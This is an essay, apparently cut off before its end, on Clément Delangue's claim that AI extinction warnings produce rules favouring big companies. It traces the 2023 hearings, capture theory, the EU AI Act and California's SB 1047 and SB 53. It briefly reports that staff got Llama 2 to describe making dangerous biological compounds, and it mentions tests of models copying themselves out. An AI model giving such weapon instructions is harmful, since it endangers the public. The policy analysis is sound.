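# Clément Delangue's argument that warnings of AI doom lead to rules favouring large companies

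## The extinction warnings of 2023 and what regulatory capture means

Clément Delangue is the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing open AI models. He started the company with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. According to the investment research firm Sacra, it found its market in 2018, after it gave away the code library it had built to run the chatbot. Much like GitHub for software, the platform lets developers upload models and datasets for other people to download, adapt and build on. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, and Jensen Huang's announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), put the platform at more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Hugging Face earns money from team and enterprise subscriptions, which add access controls, security and support, according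 to AI Engineer's *Compression at the Edge* (2026). These customers pay for tools to use with models that mostly come from other developers. If publishing a model became legally risky or expensive, Hugging Face would have fewer models to host and could sell less.

Many of those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Since 2023 Delangue has argued that frightening messages about AI, above all from the companies building the strongest models, can lead to rules that are too burdensome for small developers and open-source projects. The background to this argument is a period of about ten weeks in the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers and executives began to speak publicly about existential risk from AI, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Some of them also began to propose laws.

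### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The warnings of 2023 began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among those who signed. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published open models, also signed.

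In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff stressed that they were not asking for a ban on all AI research and that the pause concerned very few developers. The letter is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings were a plan by incumbents, the companies already established in a market, because the pause would have affected OpenAI first. A laboratory trying to catch up might have gained from it, but it would hardly have affected a small developer with no model near GPT-4.

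Licensing entered the discussion on 16 May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. A licensing rule requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model, whereas a registration rule requires them only to notify the government. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself out into the world, and audits by independent experts.

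Senator Jon Ossoff then asked where the law should draw its line. Altman said the easiest answer was a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the legal duties begin, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the line would work under a different framework. Altman also acknowledged the danger that Delangue worries about, a burden that "a company like us could handle" and a smaller one could not. But he did not propose exempting small developers completely, since a smaller model can also do serious harm.

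The large companies at the hearing disagreed about regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest, rather than on the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter, went further than Altman in some respects. He wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on drug approval, and an agency able to recall products afterwards. Although he favoured strict regulation, Marcus also brought up regulatory capture at the same hearing, describing rules that change little in practice but burden small companies so heavily that only big ones can comply. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned near the end that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger".

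One of Altman's answers gives critics more support, because it shows the head of a leading company telling senators that a market with few leaders has advantages for safety. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected a relatively small number of companies at the frontier and saw some benefit in that, because a few companies are easier to watch. He also said there should be enough of them for consumers to have a choice.

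Six days later Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a more ambitious scheme in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. An international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They proposed that companies and open-source projects be allowed to develop models below that threshold without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

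Read literally, that exemption would have covered almost everything on Hugging Face in 2023. It is less clear how long that would have lasted, because open models improve and will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. A newcomer hoping to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would also need the licence. Altman's own enthusiasm did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that two years later he asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down". This is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to license rivals out of the market, but it is compatible with a company that supports whichever rule suits it at the time.

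The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It said in a single sentence that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI deserves the kind of worldwide attention that governments give to pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three led companies building frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time.

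Many of the other signatories had no AI product to sell. Alan Robock studies climate at Rutgers University, Laurence Tribe is a constitutional lawyer and emeritus professor at Harvard, and Bill McKibben writes about the environment. Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts, co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Mostaque signed this statement too. The organisers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed; Meta was then the best-known large publisher of open-weight models. This list is hard to explain by commercial interest alone.

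The statement also contains no policy proposals, such as a licence, an agency or a threshold. Anyone who argues that it led to rules favouring large companies has to explain how. Altman's licensing proposal cannot be one of its effects, because he made it two weeks earlier.

### Capture, and barriers that nobody sought

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it governs, usually its largest firms, instead of the public. *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the usual source for the idea, although it doesn't use the phrase. Stigler's central thesis was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

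Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries try to obtain from the state, which alone has the power to coerce. An industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), and fix prices. Subsidies have a drawback for existing firms, because new firms arrive and claim a share of the money. Control over entry keeps the gain among the existing firms. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He hypothesised from such cases that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. A government licence for training large AI models would be a control of this kind.

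Other parts of Stigler's article give Delangue's argument less support. Stigler found that small firms often have more political influence than their market share would give them. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler also accepted that the state sometimes imposes unwanted regulation on an industry, though he thought such cases exceptional.

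Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, object that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. Stigler found that American states with short railway hauls set stricter weight limits on lorries, and took this as a sign that railways were suppressing a competitor. But states with long hauls may have fewer people, so heavy lorries would endanger fewer of them. Similarly, an AI rule that suits OpenAI might also protect the public, so knowing that OpenAI benefits is not enough to explain why the rule was adopted.

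Some rules raise barriers to entry even though no firm sought that result. The economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, gives two examples, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). American drug law requires proof that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large established companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Such rules can be worth having on balance and still reduce competition.

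The two charges need different evidence. To show capture, a critic has to trace a rule to the firms that wanted it, or at least show that it ended up serving them at the public's expense. To show that a rule created a barrier nobody sought, the critic needs only the compliance costs and the size of the firms paying them. In public arguments about AI, people easily move from the second charge to the first, and a small developer forced to give up may not care which is true. The difference matters for the remedy, because a lawmaker can fix an accidental barrier with an exemption, but a firm that wanted the barrier will lobby against the exemption.

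### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, offered a model that has room for sincere campaigners. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, took the name from laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no lawful competition on those days. The two groups did not have to conspire to support the same laws.

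Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle made the stronger claim that lasting social regulation needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor money is enough alone. Yandle added that the bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while the Baptists may care mostly about the principle. The main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including those that burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, whose coal was now at less of a disadvantage.

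In this model, people like Robock and Tribe were the Baptists of 2023 and the frontier companies were possible bootleggers. The fit is imperfect, because Altman and Amodei signed the warning and also run companies that a licensing regime might protect. Yandle had seen something similar in climate politics, where business interests turned up "in Baptist costumes". An executive can fear a technology and also stand to profit from its regulation. The model is useful because people can apply it without deciding how sincere Altman is. It also doesn't bear on whether AI could cause extinction. Alcohol did real harm, regardless of who profited from closing the bars. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on its details, including where its threshold lies, whether it treats existing firms more leniently than new ones, and who can afford to comply.

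### What a licence costs, and what money cannot buy

A licence with a fixed price burdens small companies far more than large ones. Suppose a licence costs every applicant $2 million a year in fees, lawyers and testing. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 50 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $4 million, which would probably close or never apply. If the start-up also paid 0.02 per cent, its bill would be $800, and under an exemption like the one OpenAI proposed, it would pay nothing.

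The large company may even gain overall if the licence keeps out rivals who would have cost it more than $2 million in profit. Yandle describes a similar real case, in which the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the northern spotted owl. Meanwhile, restrictions on federal forests took more than five million acres away from loggers, timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81 per cent on the year before.

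A publisher of open weights may be unable to comply with some rules, however much money it has. Under the recall power that Marcus wanted, a company that runs a model on its own servers could obey an order by switching off access. A developer who has released the weights could delete the download page but could not retrieve the copies already on other people's machines. A duty to monitor every user, or to install a correction in every running copy, raises the same difficulty. Supporters of regulation can reply, with some force, that if nobody can undo a release, that is a reason to examine the model beforehand. Even so, these duties fall much harder on open developers than on closed ones, even if lawmakers never considered open developers.

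For Delangue's argument to succeed, three things must hold:

1. The warnings move lawmakers. It is not enough that alarming statements and new bills appeared in the same years, since legislators also had fraud, privacy, elections and their regrets about social media in mind.
2. The resulting rules weigh more heavily on small or open developers than on large ones, once their thresholds and exemptions are taken into account.
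3. Large firms seek those rules or gain from them. If they do neither, small developers may still have a serious complaint about cost, but the rules do not favour large companies.

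## What Delangue argued in 2023

In an interview with TIME and in testimony to the House of Representatives, Delangue treated the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in its own right. He did not discuss the extinction statement in either. On 21 June, three weeks after the statement appeared, TIME (2023) quoted him as saying that the biggest risk was to have "power and understanding controlled and concentrated in the hands of a few".

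### Power and understanding

In a longer interview for its list of influential people in AI, TIME asked Delangue about the argument that dangerous technology is easier to control when only a few big companies have it. Altman had made a similar argument to Senator Booker in May. Delangue replied that companies may have good intentions but are by nature private, profit-seeking organisations. In the long run, he said, spreading the technology more widely creates "more counterpowers and fewer risks". He thought wider access would also help governments, because regulators can't regulate something they don't understand and can't see into.

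Delangue argued that concentrated power was a worse danger than catastrophic misuse, but he did not argue that such misuse was impossible. Someone who takes extinction seriously could agree with him about profit-seeking companies and still want few of them to hold dangerous models, since each additional holder might misuse one. His answer to misuse was that Hugging Face could enforce community standards and that developers could share a model only with selected people, such as researchers.

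The claim about understanding is easier to accept, but it supports open models less than Delangue suggested. A government can examine a model without the developer releasing it publicly. Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard who had led Twitter's work on accountability in machine learning, gave an example at the House hearing on 22 June. According to the transcript (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), she told members that Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give access to their models under an arrangement the British government had announced. Delangue's point is therefore a better argument for compulsory transparency than for publishing weights.

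### The House testimony

Delangue, one of five witnesses at that hearing, told the committee that 15,000 companies and other organisations were building with AI through Hugging Face and had shared more than 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week. He said openness gave civil society, academics and policymakers the means to "counterbalance the power of big private companies".

The prepared version, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), is more cautious than the speech. He argued that outsiders with access to a model and its training data can audit it and find illegal or harmful material that would stay hidden in a closed system. But he conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and wrote that every system, however open, needs some protection against misuse. The protections he described included moderation by the community and gated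 access, in which a developer decides who may download a model. He also wanted detailed documentation of models and datasets, partly because developers who have to write down a serious risk may be less inclined to pursue the work that creates it. He asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that had written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

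Delangue did not oppose all regulation. He cited a Stanford study that measured AI developers against the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, which was then unfinished. BigScience, an open research project in which Hugging Face took part, was the only one to score above 75 per cent, while several others, including Anthropic, scored below 25 per cent. Anyone who distrusts Altman's licence because it suited OpenAI has the same reason to distrust disclosure rules, which suited Hugging Face, though those rules may still be good.

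The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could avoid passing regulations that stifle innovation. Delangue proposed regulating particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves, and only in sectors where the risks are greater. He compared AI to software, where he thought the important thing was to regulate the final uses "rather than software in general". Under this approach, a medical regulator would examine a diagnostic tool, but nobody would need to approve the general model it was built on. Montgomery had asked the Senate for something similar on behalf of IBM five weeks earlier, so small companies were not alone in holding this position.

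Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had just told Lucas that he doubted this would be enough, because with large general-purpose models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". The software parallel works well for one of Delangue's own examples, a bank's customer-service chatbot, which has a known purpose and a regulated owner. It works less well for a model found after release to be good at writing malicious code, because anyone who uses it for that is already breaking the law and isn't supervised by a sector regulator.

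Delangue did not mention extinction or the licensing of developers in his written testimony or in two hours of discussion, though others at the hearing raised both. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that some people saw existential risks in AI. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called licensing "a common proposal". The only licences in Delangue's testimony are Open Responsible AI Licenses, terms that a developer attaches to a model to forbid certain uses.

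When the witnesses discussed concentration, they mostly talked about the price of computing. Shahin Farshchi, whose venture capital firm had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. He complained that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investor's own computing services. Lofgren recalled Altman telling members of Congress that others might not be able to catch up in computing power. Delangue's remedy was public investment, including the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers computing power and data. Regulation had not caused the concentration, since a few companies already dominated the field before Congress had passed any law on frontier models. Pointing to concentration is therefore not enough to make a case against regulation,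 and a critic has to show that a rule would make it worse.

### A release that nobody can take back

Matheny also raised an objection that Delangue never directly answered. When Representative Brian Babin asked how the United States could keep basic AI research open without endangering national security, Matheny said that people were only beginning to learn how the largest models could help someone develop cyber or biological weapons or spread disinformation on a massive scale. He wanted the law to require some red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, before developers publish or open-source the largest models. He said that we would be "unable to take it back" after release.

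On the safety of open source, Delangue said that when we keep things secret and "try to hurt open science", we slow down the United States more than China. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can undo a release. Matheny also wasn't asking for secrecy, since a developer whose model did well in the tests could still publish it.

Representative Ted Lieu asked Delangue how America could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue answered that America led because of open science, and noted that the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design that researchers had described in a public paper. Lieu said he was fine with open research but doubted that everything should be open source. Delangue's example doesn't settle that doubt, because a well-funded laboratory can learn from a paper how to build a system, but anyone with the right hardware can run a finished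 system once its weights are published.

His written testimony contains a better argument, that openness helps safety research. Researchers at the University of Maryland had used OPT, a language model Meta had released, to study watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in machine-written text so that software can recognise it later. Outsiders can do such work more easily when they have the model itself. But this benefit comes after release, and Matheny was concerned with what to check beforehand. Researchers could also learn a good deal from weaker open models while testers examined the strongest ones before release.

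Delangue came closest to answering the objection when he endorsed gated access and staged releases, in which a developer widens access step by step and can stop if something goes wrong. He thus accepted in practice that some models should not go to everybody at once. But these safeguards were voluntary and could fail. VentureBeat noted that two weeks before the hearing, senators had questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over the leak of its LLaMA model. Meta had intended the weights only for approved researchers.

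So his replies do not answer the point about irreversibility. A stronger reply would have been that an open model adds little to what a malicious person can already find with a search engine or do with another model. If the added danger is tiny, it hardly matters that the release is permanent. The added danger may well have been tiny for most open models in 2023, but somebody would have to measure it, and for a powerful new model they would have to do so before the release. This is roughly what Matheny was asking for.

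The practical disagreement was smaller than it sounded. Matheny wanted tests only for very large models. He also proposed that companies report their largest training runs, giving 10^26 operations as an example. Hardly any of the 200,000 models on Hugging Face can have been near that size. Delangue told Lieu that he expected the future of AI to lie in smaller, specialised models, which Matheny's tests would not cover. The tests might still affect Hugging Face's users if a company like Meta decided that testing was too much trouble and stopped publishing the large models those users adapt.

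The same worry came up in September at the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, private meetings between senators and invited experts. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Tristan Harris of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology said his staff had got Llama 2, Meta's newest open model, to describe how to make dangerous biological compounds. Harris's claim doesn't show that the instructions would have worked, or that they were hard to find elsewhere. But if they were a real danger, it was too late for the tests Matheny wanted, because Meta had made the model free to the public in July.

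### Registration as a middle course

Lofgren preferred registration to licensing. She said Congress often doesn't know enough to design a licensing system, and that the technology was moving so fast that legislators or agencies might make mistakes. She found the idea of licensing large models "very daunting" when even their creators did not fully understand them. She thought registration would still let the government oversee developers and let outside auditors examine the models.

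She invited anyone on the panel to respond. Chowdhury answered, but Delangue did not. Chowdhury feared that onerous licensing would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that a licence might be needed only once a product affected a certain number of people.

Registration would address much of what worried Delangue. Filling in a form is far easier for a small developer than making an application that an agency can refuse, and the audits Lofgren had in mind are close to the outside scrutiny Delangue was asking for. Registration would do less to address Matheny's concerns, because a government that only receives a notice cannot stop a dangerous release. The two approaches could be combined, with registration for large training runs and compulsory tests for the few models above a high threshold. Matheny's proposals, which included a reporting duty and safety tests, already roughly resembled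 this. Whether such a scheme remained a light burden would depend on who could later lower the threshold and what happened to developers whose models failed the tests.

### The charge that LeCun and Ng made

Delangue also attended the first Senate forum, on 13 September, with Altman and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to the attendee list in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*. Hugging Face lists his written statement to the forum among its policy papers. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked the participants whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every one of them raised a hand, according to his later remarks, published by Senate Democrats. Delangue and Altman therefore agreed that government had a role, but differed over what the rules should be.

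Eight days later, Delangue appeared on the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *The Hugging Face case for open AI* (2023). According to the programme's summary, he defended open models as Washington considered new regulations, calling the models safe and necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. The summary brings together regulation and market power, which his House testimony does not. But the claim is about what would happen without open models, and it does not accuse anyone of seeking the regulations to increase those companies' power.

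Two of his allies made that accusation at the end of October. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. LeCun was addressing Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. He said Tegmark and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving these lobbyists ammunition, which in Yandle's terms made Tegmark a Baptist and Altman a bootlegger.

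Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and by then ran an investment firm, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were creating fear that AI would lead to human extinction. His accusation went further than LeCun's, which was that three executives were exploiting a fear that other people sincerely held. Ng's claim is harder to defend, because so many of the people who signed the extinction statement had no AI product to protect.

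Delangue made neither charge in his House testimony or his TIME interview. He named no executive there and did not suggest that anyone was exaggerating a danger for gain. He allowed that companies "might have good intentions", and his complaint about concentrated power would stand even if they all did. That makes his 2023 argument easier to defend than LeCun's or Ng's, but he did not explain how frightening messages lead to rules that favour large companies.

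Others gave parts of that explanation without accusing anybody. In July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways" (*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, 2023). In a statement to the Senate's eighth forum on 6 December, the venture capitalist Martin Casado warned that doomsday predictions made without evidence could cause panic and lead to "misguided regulations" that stifle innovation (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

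Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that the senators' guests at that meeting, which Ng also attended, discussed whether alarm about AI came from genuine fear or from other motives. Miller also reported that, according to attendees, the group quickly rejected the capture theory. This is weak evidence, because the guests included senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders could not hear the group's reasons.

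Stuart Russell, who was also in the room, questioned the motives of those who dismissed the risk. He told Miller that a number of guests had put the probability of doom at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with "a financial interest in the matter". Fortune (2023) had reported that executives' recommendations at the first forum largely followed their companies' interests. For example, Zuckerberg, whose company gave its models away, praised open source. Delangue's advice also suited his company, Hugging Face, but his position was more awkward than Zuckerberg's because some of the big companies whose power he wanted to counterbalance owned part of it. Quartz (2023) listed Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors.

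## The laws and bills that followed, and which companies backed them

On 30 October 2023, within days of LeCun's and Ng's accusations, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need a licence. These requirements applied to hardly anyone. Eight months later, the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of a California bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the order, but it gave the company little protection from competitors, because no small developer was likely to train a model large enough to be covered. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

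The order also required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024, about a year after the extinction statement, the department reported that the evidence did not justify restricting them. It recommended that the government keep watching for dangerous capabilities in case it needed to act later.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, too early for the Act to be a good example of a law that the warnings produced. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, in what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as a scramble to deal with generative AI. In July 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub and several other organisations asked legislators to make those rules proportionate for open developers, and they partly did so. Developers who publish a model under a free licence are exempt from the Act's technical documentation requirement, but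 they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

This exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, used almost four times that amount. The exemption therefore covers most small open developers, but the largest open models face much the same rules as closed ones. In 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code for complying with these rules, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

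### What SB 1047 required

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is a better test of Delangue's argument. It shows how the extinction statement could lead to a bill. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the statement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the statement in full in its analysis, named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, and recommended the bill as oversight to prevent a loss of control that might end in human extinction. Wiener also had other reasons, including the harm that unchecked technology had done over the previous decade, but the warnings clearly influenced lawmakers.

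The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

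The state's Attorney General could sue a developer who broke the rules, but no agency had to approve a model before its release, so the rules did not amount to licensing. The June draft had come closer. From 2028, it would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model.

The bill's $100 million cost test protected small developers more than its threshold of 10^26 operations did. Together the two figures imply a price of $1 for 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million. A start-up that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is not small by ordinary standards.

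Hugging Face was more pessimistic. In a joint letter to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) predicted that start-ups, researchers and universities would soon pass the compute threshold. They did not mention that a model would also have to cost more than $100 million to be covered. They also complained that a new state body would have too much freedom to decide which models to cover. This complaint was stronger in the case of fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model by training it further. Under the June draft, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations took over responsibility for it. That rule had no minimum cost, and from 2027 the new body could have lowered the number of operations. The legislature later added a minimum cost of $10 million.

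The three organisations also objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" about what other people did with their models. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The final bill asked for "reasonable care" instead. The three organisations called themselves strong supporters of effective regulation and did not accuse any large company of wanting the bill. Delangue's part is harder to judge, but Ng later named him in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* among those who had been instrumental in defeating the bill, as someone "who championed openness".

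### Shutdown and modified copies

The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers most, because they cannot recall weights they have released. Wiener's early text tried to exclude copies held by other people, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed the duty so that it covered modified models only if they were "controlled by the developer", and the final bill applied the same limit to the original model. The duty would then have required a company like Meta only to be able to shut down its own servers.

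A harder problem was that the developer's safety plan had to deal with changes other people might make after release, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could do this reliably. They noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, whereas about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one for every 65 million, could begin to change how a model behaves. OpenAI can monitor how customers fine-tune a model on its servers and can refuse, but a publisher of open weights has to anticipate every change before release.

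In an important concession, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so an open model that merely repeated a textbook would not have put its developer at risk. Delangue could have made a similar argument about added danger against Matheny. Overall, SB 1047 would have burdened open developers more than closed ones, but it would have applied directly only to very rich developers.

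Opponents therefore relied on an indirect effect. They argued that companies such as Meta would stop publishing models for fear of liability, which would hurt the start-ups using those models, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). That is plausible, since Meta's Llama had more than 300 million downloads. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese laboratories had become the global default for open-weight AI by October 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, but SB 1047 did not cause this, because it never became law.

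### The companies that fought the bill

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a bill that required no licence, though Altman, its chief executive, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. OpenAI told Wiener that it supported some of the bill's aims but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affected national security and competition with China. It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California.

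Meta objected to the bill as a publisher of open weights. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of standards that did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill neither covered start-ups nor banned open sourcing. Google also wrote to lawmakers. The Markup quoted Google as saying that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, though ThePrint attributed a similar warning to Meta.

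Anthropic was the main exception, though its support was hesitant. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. It wanted to drop the proposed state body, let companies decide the content of their safety plans, and punish bad plans mainly after a catastrophe. Four weeks later, after the legislature had accepted many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. In the same letter Anthropic (2024) said that the burden was feasible for companies like itself and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, also supported the bill, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

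A critic could argue that the bill favoured Anthropic, which already had a safety plan of the kind the bill demanded. Some of its competitors did not, so the law would have created new work for them and little for Anthropic. But Anthropic's other requests would have helped small developers, which makes them difficult to explain as an attempt to keep newcomers out. It asked that the state be allowed to raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so that fewer developers would fall under the law, and it proposed the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

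The claim that large companies sought the rule mostly fails for SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta had the money to comply and would have gained if the bill had badly hurt their smaller rivals, yet they tried to stop it. They may have been holding out for a federal law they could influence more easily, and OpenAI did ask for a federal law. But if both support for a bill and opposition to it count as proof of regulatory capture, no evidence could count against the theory.

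The opponents also had commercial interests. Meta wanted to keep publishing Llama, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also objected, held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Hugging Face, Meta and IBM all belonged to the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI. In Yandle's terms, the university researchers who worried about losing open models were also Baptists, with Meta as their bootlegger.

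### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was therefore objecting to the threshold that spared small developers. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That objection is closer to the use-based regulation Delangue had recommended to Congress, but a law based on use could cover a small company selling a medical tool without covering a huge general model.

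A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who report risks. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, nor does it forbid the release of risky ones, so it creates no special difficulty for open-weight models.

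Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) noted that no other large AI company had yet done so. The law largely gave Anthropic what it had requested in July 2024, which was for the state to enforce honesty about safety plans and let companies decide what the plans contain. However, it applies to Anthropic and spares small developers, which is the opposite of what Delangue feared. If there was capture, it produced a law too weak to burden the industry. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

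### The weakness of compute thresholds

Most of these rules exempt small developers by covering only models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, a regulator can check it against electricity and computing bills, and for years it was a fair guide to both cost and capability. A student fine-tuning a model from Hugging Face could be sure the law did not apply.

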